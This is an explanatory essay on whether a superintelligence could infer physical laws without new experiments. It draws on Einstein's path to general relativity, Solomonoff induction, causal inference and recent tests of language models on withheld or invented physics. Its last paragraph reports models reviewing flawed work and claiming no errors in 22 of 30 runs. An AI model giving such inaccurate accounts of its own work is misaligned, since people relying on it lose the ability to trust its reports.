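British astronomers led by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested the prediction during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. They measured 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds at Sobral in Brazil and 1.61 ± 0.30 on the island of Príncipe. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, but the astronomers set that result aside because the images were blurred. The 1919 evidence was less clear-cut than its reputation suggests, though later measurements have confirmed the prediction much more precisely.

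### Whether Newton's theory was in trouble

Zahavy, who argues that language models cannot leap to new premises, claims that Newton's theory "faced no empirical crisis" when Einstein replaced it. He quotes the physicist Roger Penrose making the same point. A program designed only to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost none to work on.

Einstein did have very little data about gravity that Newton's theory couldn't explain. But he had more to work with than this account suggests:

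- Inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy puts the precision of the tests at one part in 10³ for Newton, 10⁷ for Laplace and 10⁹ for Loránd Eötvös.
- Nobody had managed to detect the ether.
- Maxwell's equations and Newton's law were each accurate across a huge range of cases, so any new theory had to reproduce both.
- Mercury's orbit was wrong by about 43 arcseconds a century.

The mismatch in Mercury's orbit was small but well established. Einstein's paper gave the astronomers' value as 45 ± 5 arcseconds a century, nine times the uncertainty. Some astronomers did question Newton's law, contrary to Zahavy's claim that scientists were too confident in it to do so. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. That change moves Mercury's perihelion by the right amount, but it would also turn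 the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds a century, which Ernest Brown's more accurate calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out in 1903.

Einstein took Mercury seriously from the start. In December 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated that the *Entwurf* theory gave only about 18 arcseconds. Zahavy himself lists Mercury among the reasons Einstein lost faith in that theory.

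The claim is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The anomaly did not force anyone to give up Newton's law, and Einstein kept the *Entwurf* theory for two years after it had failed to explain Mercury. Most of the pressure to replace Newton's law came from outside astronomy, from experiments on electricity, magnetism and light that supported laws contradicting it. If the evidence for those laws had been poor, Einstein would have had little reason to worry about the contradiction.

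The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a different sort of evidence. It agreed with Newton's theory, so it would never have shown up as a prediction error. Einstein later recalled that he had believed it was exact before he knew of Eötvös's experiments. He noticed that Newton's theory didn't explain it. A superintelligence could search existing knowledge for other precise coincidences that accepted theories leave unexplained, which seems one of the more promising ways to find new laws without new experiments.

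### Nordström's rival theory

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström found a different way to resolve the same contradiction between special relativity and Newton's gravity. His 1913 theory describes gravity with one number at each point instead of ten. It agrees with special relativity, conserves energy and reduces to Newton's law when gravity is weak. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it too could be written as a theory of curved spacetime, with a single equation.

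Nordström's theory was simpler than Einstein's and just as consistent, but it gives the wrong results:

| Theory | Extra movement of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds a century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström (1913) | −7 | 0 |
| *Entwurf* (1913) | +18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity (1915) | +43 | 1.75 |
| Measured | About +43 | 1.61 and 1.98 in 1919; close to 1.75 since |

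The minus sign means Mercury's perihelion would move backwards. In Nordström's theory, gravity stretches space and time by the same factor at each point, which leaves the paths of light rays straight.

In 1913 the data on Mercury counted against both theories, but not decisively. Hugo von Seeliger had argued that dust near the Sun might be disturbing the planet, and a theorist could have assumed whatever amount of dust made a theory fit the data. The bending of starlight was a better test. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to measure it during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians detained him. If he had succeeded, he would probably have found that both theories were wrong.

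A reasoner who chose the simplest theory of gravity consistent with special relativity would have picked Nordström's. Choosing between it and general relativity required a measurement, but by November 1915 the existing measurements of Mercury's orbit were enough. General relativity explained the orbit without any dust around the Sun, whereas Nordström's theory would have needed enough dust to add about 50 arcseconds of precession per century.

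In 1971 David Lovelock proved that Einstein's equations are essentially the only ones possible if spacetime has four dimensions, the metric alone describes gravity, energy is conserved locally, and the equations contain no derivatives of the metric beyond the second. The proof doesn't fix the value of the cosmological constant, which astronomers have to measure. It also doesn't show that its assumptions are true of the world. Nordström's theory falls outside the proof because it restricts which metrics are allowed, and other theories do because they add a second field.

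### Quantum gravity

Physicists now face another contradiction between successful theories. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two places at once. In general relativity, the particle's mass curves spacetime, but the theory cannot describe a combination of two different curvatures.

The obvious approach, treating gravity like the other forces as an exchange of particles called gravitons, produces infinities in the calculations. Theories of the other forces also produce infinities, but physicists can absorb them into a few measured quantities, such as the electron's charge. With gravity, each more accurate calculation requires additional measured quantities, without limit.

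String theory avoids the infinities by replacing particles that meet at a point with strings that split and join. It reproduces general relativity at large distances. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, notes that string theory's usual equations are a series of approximations and don't settle what happens when they fail. Loop quantum gravity starts from the geometry of space instead, but nobody has shown in general that it leads back to Einstein's equations.

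Nobody has the data to choose between these theories. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies of about 10¹⁹ GeV, roughly a million billion times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. According to Science 2.0, astronomers may find an indirect test, since some objects in space reach energies that no accelerator can. But physicists don't yet have an observation that could test quantum gravity the way Mercury's orbit tested general relativity.

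### A theory written with GPT-6 Astra

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, of Stanford University and OpenAI, posted his proposal on 25 November 2026. He writes that he developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that the 83-page preprint doesn't specify which steps the model produced.

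Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of how Chandrasekaran and the model divided the work. It reports an October talk in which he described his research on black holes. He chose the question and the physical assumptions and judged the answers, while AI agents did calculations, tried other approaches and reviewed arguments. If he worked the same way on quantum gravity, the conjecture was his and the model mostly contributed derivation.

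The proposal starts with null cones, the surfaces traced by flashes of light. Two of them can enclose a region of spacetime called a causal diamond. In general relativity, starting data must satisfy certain constraints, which can be solved exactly on null cones. Chandrasekaran solves the constraints first, applies quantum rules to the data that remain free, and then joins neighbouring regions by adding up all possible states on their shared boundary.

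His main claim is that each of these sums is finite. As a check, he calculates how likely a pair of gravitons is to appear and vanish on a null cone. Physicists usually expand such a calculation in powers of G, the strength of gravity, which here gives infinity. He gets a finite answer by doing the whole sum first. A simpler example shows that this is mathematically possible. Adding up 1/(x(1 + Gx)) over all x from 1 to infinity gives log(1 + 1/G), which is about 4.6 when G is 0.01. But if you expand in powers of G first, even the leading term, 1/x, adds up to infinity.

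He also claims that a causal diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states. He uses his theory to derive the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, which is proportional to the area of its horizon, along with a small correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. He also recovers Einstein's equations, with their first quantum corrections, from the theory at low energies.

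These checks are weaker evidence than Mercury's orbit was for Einstein's theory. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so matching the formula or Sen's correction shows only agreement with other theorists. The correction had also been published, so both Chandrasekaran and the model could have found it. A few days before the preprint appeared, Science 2.0 warned that a match is weak evidence if the answer may have been in a model's training data, and recommended asking how many candidate theories the researchers had tried. Faisal notes that the preprint covers only gravity without matter and offers no experimental test.

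The most detailed public criticism came from Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London who works on a rival theory. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, accepts that Chandrasekaran solves the constraints correctly in the classical theory. But there is more than one way to solve them, and different ways will probably lead to different quantum theories. He also makes three more specific objections:

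- The theory has to give the same physics in any coordinates, as general relativity does. Chandrasekaran assumes this as an axiom and doesn't show that any theory satisfies all his axioms.
- The calculation of black hole entropy doesn't count the black hole's microscopic states. It relies on the claim that a region has finitely many states, and the proof of that claim assumes that a related sum is finite.
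- The derivation of Einstein's equations uses a quantum operator for energy that the preprint never constructs.

The two physicists flatly disagree on the first of these. Chandrasekaran says an appendix shows that his version of gravity satisfies the axioms, so specialists will have to check that claim.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21 and judged that the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. He hasn't checked every detail of their work, so his own objections deserve more weight than this count.

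The mathematician Peter Woit was harsher, calling the preprint "worthless slop" in the comments on his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026). When a reader replied that it seemed clear and well explained, Woit answered that he had seen thousands of papers on quantum gravity make similar claims and fail, and asked why anyone should spend time on this one. Such a track record is a good reason to doubt the preprint at the outset, but it isn't evidence of a specific mistake.

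According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri said the preprint contained work that would once have taken years. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said it had no testable hypotheses and overlapped with published ideas.

The objections give good reason to think Chandrasekaran hasn't established his theory, though they don't show his approach is hopeless. Oppenheim and Woit point out that physicists have nothing like Lean to check such claims, and even a checked derivation would leave the axioms untested.

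### Support without observations

The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks a theory can earn some trust before anyone tests it. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), he gives three reasons why string theorists might reasonably believe their theory. They have looked hard for alternatives and found no good ones. String theory also explains things it wasn't designed to explain, since physicists first proposed strings to describe the strong force and only later realised that they produce gravity. Finally, earlier theories that physicists trusted for similar reasons, such as the Standard Model with its Higgs boson, later passed their tests.

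Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger later used probability theory to show how a failed search for rivals can support a theory. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few serious rivals or many. If it has few, it has an 80% chance of being true, and a search for rivals will fail 90% of the time. If it has many, it has a 10% chance of being true, and the search will fail 30% of the time. Before the search, the theory has a 45% chance of being true. After a failed search, it is three times as likely to have few rivals as many, and its chance of being true rises to about 63%.

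The main objection is that the search may have failed because rivals are hard to think of. If it would fail 90% of the time in either case, the failure is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 45%. History partly supports this objection. In 1890, nobody had found a good alternative to Newton's theory of gravity. General relativity came 25 years later, and thinking of it took unfamiliar ideas about time and geometry.

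Dawid answers this objection with the track record of earlier theories, whose success suggests that physicists don't usually overlook better rivals. But that record has the same survivorship bias as the record of predicted particles. It includes the Higgs boson and should also include supersymmetry, which many physicists trusted for similar reasons and which the Large Hadron Collider has not confirmed.

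Dawid argues that string theory gains support from having no good rivals. A superintelligence could make this argument much stronger if it searched for rivals and found none, because a failed search is stronger evidence when the searcher is good at finding alternatives. People could test its ability on old problems, for instance by checking whether it could come up with both Nordström's and Einstein's theories of gravity from what physicists knew in 1907. But it might instead find dozens of consistent theories of quantum gravity, and string theory would then lose this support.

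## How much observation is needed to single out a law

Einstein used measurements of light, falling bodies and Mercury's orbit to arrive at general relativity. In *That Alien Message*, which is mostly a short story, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence could come up with the theory from three frames of webcam video.

In the story, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. After about seven weeks they have transmitted 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. The bits form a grid, and after years of analysis two explanations survive: it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what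 the automaton theories predicted.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims only that a far better reasoner would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and he allows that such a reasoner might still favour Newton's theory. His story also shows the limits of thinking without new data, since a planet full of geniuses thought for ten years without choosing between two explanations, and 128 new bits were then enough to decide.

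### Odds and bits

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For two hypotheses A and B, it gives

odds after = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

Suppose a jar holds 1,024 fair coins and one coin with two heads. You pick a coin at random, so the odds that it has two heads are 1 to 1,024. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does half the time, so each flip that lands heads doubles the odds. After ten heads in a row the odds are even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1. Each doubling is one bit of evidence.

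The prior, meaning the odds we give each law before seeing the data, can matter as much as the evidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with ravens. Suppose the world has a million ravens and the first thousand we see are all black. If we started by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely, the chance that all million are black is now 0.1%. If we had instead put half our confidence in "all ravens are black" and spread the other half evenly over every proportion, the chance would be 99.9%.

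Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what anyone can learn from data, but argues that people are nowhere near them. On average, a yes-or-no observation can't rule out more than half of the remaining probability. If "yes" has probability p, then a "yes" rules out the 1 − p that predicted "no", and a "no" rules out the p that predicted "yes". The average amount ruled out is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. Repeating a message adds no information, and a bit that has no correlation with a quantity carries no information about it.

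### A prior for every computable hypothesis

Around 1960 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. He treated each hypothesis as a program that prints the data and gave a program of K bits a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next bit, the reasoner takes all the programs that have matched the data so far and compares the total weight of those that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

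*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of two Python programs. One prints zeros forever and takes two short lines. The other prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, which takes several more lines. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has more weight, so the reasoner expects another zero.

Suppose a reasoner uses this method on data produced by a program of k bits. The probabilities it gives to the wrong value of each bit add up to at most about 0.69k (k ln 2, plus a constant that depends on the programming language), however long the data continue. For a program of 10,000 bits, that is about 6,900. The true program alone contributes 2⁻ᵏ to the probability that the reasoner gives to the whole sequence. That probability is the product of the probabilities given to the correct bits, so the reasoner can't keep giving them low probabilities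 without the product falling below 2⁻ᵏ.

This seems to support Yudkowsky's claim. One defender of it guessed that the equations of general relativity and quantum physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel colour image holds 24 million bits.

But the program has to produce the whole video, so besides the laws it must specify the camera, the lighting and every speckle on the apple. Those details probably take far more bits than the laws do. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff's result justifies using his method on long sequences of low complexity. A webcam video is long, but it doesn't have low complexity because of all this detail.

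Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study prediction when only some of the bits follow a simple pattern. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is simple even though the films are not. They prove that for some patterns the total error on the predictable bits can grow without limit, though very slowly. The total of the squared errors stays finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. They don't know whether a much better bound is possible in general, though they prove one for rules that sort items into two classes within a fixed time limit. The guarantee for a simple law hidden in a messy video is therefore much weaker than Solomonoff's original result suggests.

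These results are also only about prediction. If two programs output the same video, the reasoner can predict every pixel without learning which program describes the world.

### Why nobody can build the ideal reasoner

Computing the exact weights requires knowing which programs eventually print the data. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can identify all of them. A computer can keep finding more programs that fit the data, but it cannot determine how many it has missed.

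It could use an approximation instead, but Neth uses an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 to show that every predictor a computer can run misses some computable pattern. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence by calculating which bit the predictor rates as more likely at each step and writing down the opposite. The predictor then never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adds that practical approximations also use data much less efficiently than the ideal.

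The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones", that sequence could have the shorter program. Neth explains that the predictions of the ideal reasoners for any two languages will almost certainly converge as the data grow, but they may differ at first. Two computable approximations may disagree forever.

A superintelligence could only approximate Solomonoff's method, so the method sets an upper limit on what it could learn from a video but is little help in estimating how close it would come to that limit.

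### What a falling apple can show

A computational physicist who writes as titotal has published a long reply to Yudkowsky. Titotal interprets him as claiming that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the AI's list, and that one frame each of an apple and a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's actual claim was weaker, as titotal partly acknowledges, but many of the objections apply to both versions.

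From the first few frames, an AI might work out that the world has three dimensions and contains solid objects, and that the apple is speeding up. Each later frame adds less, because it mostly confirms what the earlier frames showed.

The video shows that apples fall, but not why. Newton's law implies that two apples attract each other, yet two falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal gives a figure ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose an enormous mass out of view. It could equally suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the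 ground pulls on everything with a constant force.

The AI also could not tell that gravity weakens with the square of distance. When an apple falls one metre, the pull on it grows by about three parts in ten million under Newton's law. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the pull would grow by about five parts in ten million. No webcam could detect either change. The blade of grass doesn't help either, because its shape depends on its weight and stiffness, and the AI knows neither.

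Finally, titotal reveals that the essay's two pictures came from computer animations whose code contained neither theory of gravity, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the AI could learn from more than the apple's movement. Apples and cameras can exist only in a world with suitable chemistry, so the AI could ask which laws would produce them. It might also study the reflections and refraction in drops of water on the apple, work out the laws of light, and then derive relativity. This is closer to how Einstein found relativity, but he knew about decades of experiments on electricity and light, whereas the AI would have only the three brightness values that a webcam records at each pixel.

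Other defenders suggested that general relativity might be simpler than Newton's law to a mind that found curved geometry as natural as people find flat geometry. Critics answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write and is much easier to simulate. Ease of simulation doesn't matter here, because Solomonoff's prior depends on a program's length, not its running time. Both sides eventually agreed that general relativity looks more natural to someone who already knows special relativity, which an AI might not be able to learn from three pictures of an apple.

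### Einstein against Newton

The two theories differ at the Earth's surface by roughly GM/(Rc²). For the Earth, GM is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s², the radius R is 6.371 × 10⁶ m and c² is 8.988 × 10¹⁶ m²/s², which gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A camera 1,000 pixels wide can locate the apple to about one part in 10³, so the difference is more than a million times too small to see.

The AI could average many measurements, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. It would need about 2 × 10¹² of them, or some 2,000 years of video at 30 frames a second. Even a perfect camera might not help, because the main effect of general relativity here is that the apple accelerates very slightly faster than in Newton's theory for the same mass of the Earth. The AI hasn't been told the Earth's mass, so Newton's theory with a slightly heavier Earth would fit just as well.

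The video therefore gives the AI no practical reason to favour Einstein over Newton, and their relative odds depend entirely on the prior. If general relativity takes 10 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in Newton's favour. If it takes 1,000 more, they are about 10³⁰¹ to 1. The frames can still make both theories more likely by ruling out worlds where apples hover. Yudkowsky's claim may well be true, but largely because Solomonoff's ideal reasoner gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, so it would have been considering general relativity before it saw any frames.

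Mercury's orbit was far better evidence than any number of irrelevant pixels, even though it was a single measurement. The unexplained movement was 45 ± 5 arcseconds a century, where Einstein's theory predicted 43 and Newton's predicted 0. If the errors follow a bell curve, this gives about 58 bits of evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. The real figure was lower, because bell curves are unreliable for errors this large and dust near the Sun could also have explained the movement.

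### When no reasoner could tell

If two hypotheses give the same probabilities for all the available data, the data provide zero bits of evidence between them, and no amount of intelligence can change this. Statisticians say that such hypotheses are not "identifiable" from those data. Lorentz's ether theory and special relativity were an example.

Telling apart hypotheses that differ only slightly takes a lot of data. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. Each toss gives about 0.0003 bits of evidence on average, so even a superintelligence that could only watch the tosses would need roughly 35,000 of them to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

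Observation alone often can't distinguish cause from effect. Suppose that of every 100 people, 40 drink coffee in the evening and sleep badly, 40 do neither, 10 only drink coffee and 10 only sleep badly. Coffee might cause bad sleep, raising its rate from 20% to 80%. Or bad sleep might make people tired and lead them to drink coffee, raising the rate of coffee drinking from 20% to 80%. Both explanations predict the same four numbers, so surveying another million people would not help.

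An intervention would distinguish the two explanations. If researchers pick people at random and stop them drinking coffee in the evening, the first explanation predicts that 20% will sleep badly and the second predicts 50%. About 35 people would typically be enough to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

Observation alone can sometimes reveal the direction of causation when there are three or more variables. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. Across all cars the two faults may be unrelated, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. This pattern shows that the faults lead to the failure and not the reverse. In the worst case, every variable is connected to every other and no such pattern appears.

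*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments that worst case requires. For N variables, researchers need N − 1 experiments if they can randomise only one variable at a time, but only log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, if they can randomise any number at once.

Researchers can work out how eight variables, A to H, affect one another by randomising several at once. They randomise A, B, C and D in the first experiment, A, B, E and F in the second, and A, C, E and G in the third. For any pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable but not the other, which shows whether the randomised variable affects the other one. But A is randomised every time, so if it has no effect on B, the researchers can't yet tell whether B affects A or the two are unconnected. A fourth round, in which they observe without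 randomising anything, settles this, so they need four rounds instead of seven.

The number of experiments saved grows quickly with the number of variables. For 20,000 variables, roughly the number of human genes, 15 experiments could replace 19,999. If researchers could randomise only 16 variables at once, they would need 3,749 experiments.

These figures are optimistic because Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, and experiments that reveal exactly which variables are independent. Genes regulate one another in loops, and testing thousands of them for independence would take an enormous number of samples. If only one variable can be randomised at a time, even a superintelligence that chose each experiment in light of the earlier results would need at least N − 1 experiments in the worst case.

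### Choosing the next experiment

A better reasoner often needs fewer experiments because it chooses them well. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and every experiment gives a reliable yes or no. The best experiment is one for which half of the hypotheses predict "yes", because either answer then rules out 512 of them. Repeating this with the remaining hypotheses leaves 256 after the second experiment and only one after the tenth. Testing one hypothesis at a time takes about 512 experiments on average and could take 1,023.

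The usual way to compare experiments is by their expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty, or entropy, is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the hypotheses, where p is each one's probability. For 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it is 10 bits. The expected gain is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the experiment, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

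| Share of hypotheses predicting "yes" | Expected gain from the first experiment (bits) | Average number of experiments if the share stays the same or the experimenter tests one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 10 |
| One quarter | 0.81 | About 12 |
| One in 1,024 | 0.011 | About 512 |

An experiment can help decide between hypotheses only if they assign different probabilities to its possible results. A coin toss is unpredictable, but it gives no information about gravity because every theory of gravity assigns the same probabilities to heads and tails. In 2001 Murphy and, independently, Tong and Koller applied this idea to learning about causes by looking for the single intervention expected to reveal the most.

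*Think Twice* suggested a hundredfold saving in experiments, which is possible if the weaker reasoner tests its ideas one by one. But the table shows that a moderately good experimenter, whose experiments split the hypotheses in a ratio of one to three, is only about 20% slower than a perfect one. How much a superintelligence would save depends on how badly scientists choose their experiments now, and on whether better experiments are available.

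No reasoner can distinguish 1,024 equally likely hypotheses with nine yes-or-no answers, because nine answers have only 512 combinations. A superintelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed by designing ones with more possible results. A single measurement would be enough if it were precise enough to give a different reading for each hypothesis. The superintelligence could also rule out hypotheses by reasoning before it runs any experiments. If it proved that all but 16 contradict established laws or existing data, four yes-or-no experiments would be enough.

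## Testing whether AI systems can find a withheld theory

A current language model can explain general relativity, but its training data includes many descriptions of the theory. To test whether a model could have discovered it, researchers have to withhold the theory. Some train models only on text that predates it. Others invent a world with its own laws of physics and ask a model to work them out.

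### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Indian Institute of Science, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He sees this as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. He said that today's systems clearly couldn't pass it and that success was still a few years away. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* also quotes him using the example to illustrate the gap between human and AI creativity.

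A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, the theory's most original idea, and a first calculation of how gravity bends light, so both would be in the model's training data. The model would still have to find the geometry of curved spacetime and the right equations, which took Einstein four more years. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether a model can come up with a new principle.

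The Einstein Test is a more detailed proposal. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers, and collect what people knew before it. The system would learn from this collection, and the examiners would then describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time. They would need to word the description carefully, because stressing the facts that later proved crucial would reveal part of the answer. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

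The system could also ask a team for experimental results. The team would supply any result that scientists of the period could have obtained. For any other result, the system could design its own experiment, and the team would have to carry it out. A test of discovery by theory alone would have to exclude this help.

Grading the answers could also be difficult. Suppose a model trained on text up to 1911 came up with Nordström's theory of gravity. It would fail the test, but it would deserve a good deal of credit for resolving the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity two years before Nordström did.

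### Models trained on old text

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, cite a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. Its developer trained a language model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The developer then trained it further with a modern model as judge, and used prompts that named a contradiction in the physics of the time. The developer thinks the model is probably parroting.

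Even impressive answers would have been hard to interpret, because the judge knew modern physics and could have passed some of it to the model through the marks used in training. If a judge marks each answer out of five, one mark carries at most about 2.3 bits, but 10,000 marks could carry 23,000. That is more than the 8,000 bits that one of Yudkowsky's defenders guessed would hold the equations of general relativity and quantum physics. Training is far too inefficient to pass on the equations this way, but if a judge prefers answers that sound like Einstein, training will gradually produce more of them.

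Naming the contradiction probably gives away less. Lorentz and Poincaré had worked for years on the conflict between the behaviour of light and older ideas about motion, so Einstein didn't have to discover it. But examiners today can name only the puzzles of 1900 that led to new physics, while physicists at the time had to guess which ones would.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. General relativity was 15 years old by then, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. It could be tested instead on later ideas, such as the anti-electron, which Dirac proposed in 1931, or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

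So far, talkie's developers have mainly tested how well it can learn Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few short programs and asked it to write others, with a hundred attempts at each problem. In its best-known success, it was given a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by copying the original and changing a plus to a minus.

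Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That may be true, but a one-character change is weak evidence, especially from a model that had many attempts. All its other correct programs were also either a single simple line or a small change to an example. The historical models improved slowly as they got larger, but models of the same design trained on web text did far better.

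Later facts also got into the training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the American president in 1936 and some of the laws he had signed. The current version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers had used a program to filter out documents containing anachronisms, but an old book can have a modern introduction or the wrong date in a library's records. A footnote about a later discovery in physics could get past the filter in the same way.

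Cleaner data would be hard to produce. Ordinary software for reading scanned pages makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by people. Simple corrections raise this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge how well talkie followed instructions. Although Claude was not grading physics, this training gave an earlier version of talkie the modern habit of speaking in "listicles", the numbered lists common on websites.

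They planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. The shortage of old text could therefore keep historical models far behind current ones unless developers find ways to train equally capable models on less text. The original ChatGPT couldn't do physics research even though it was trained on text explaining relativity, so we could conclude little if a historical model of the same strength failed to discover the theory.

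### Finding the laws of an invented world

Strong modern models can take a test if the examiner makes up the physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three worlds:

- In the F = mv world, force equals mass times velocity, where in ours it equals mass times acceleration. A steady push gives a steady speed, and an object stops the moment the push ends.
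- The Aristotelian world follows ancient Greek physics. Heavy things fall faster than light ones, and smoke rises because up is where it belongs.
- In Decay World, everything that can be measured about a closed system shrinks by 1% a second, whether it is the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a sealed cup.

Zhang withheld these rules from the models and gave them ten or twelve plain descriptions of what an observer would see, for example that a block moves at its full pace the instant someone starts to pull it. A model first had to propose rules that explained all the descriptions. It then rewrote them precisely enough for someone else to apply, used them to predict new cases, and looked for errors in its own work. Zhang ran each step in a fresh session and passed on only the finished text, so the model had to predict from rules it had written down. It also had to avoid certain words,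 such as "acceleration" or "energy", which varied by world.

Each model tried each world five times. A run passed only if the rules and every prediction were right. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, the rules also had to form an orderly system without repetition.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
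| Aristotelian | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These totals make the models look worse at finding laws than they were. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions every time, and failed three runs only because its rules were badly organised. Gemini did have trouble with the physics, falling back on the ordinary law of motion in four of its five runs.

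In Decay World, the models proposed correct rules in seven of the fifteen runs. They failed most often because they described the decay of each kind of object separately and missed that a single rate applied to all of them. Even models with the right law often made mistakes when they applied it. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong amount.

The models' usual mistake was to write down the new law and then calculate with an old one, assuming that the decay applied to energy. A spinning top's energy depends on the square of its speed, so if its energy fell by 1% a second, its speed would fall by only about 0.5% a second. After 100 seconds the top would still have about 60% of its speed, but under Decay World's rule it would have 37%.

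The models were also poor at noticing their mistakes. Thirty of the 45 runs contained an error in the physics, and in 22 of these the model reviewed its work and reported no errors. This is a serious weakness when trying to discover laws without experiments, because a reasoner that can't test its ideas has to rely more on checking its own work.

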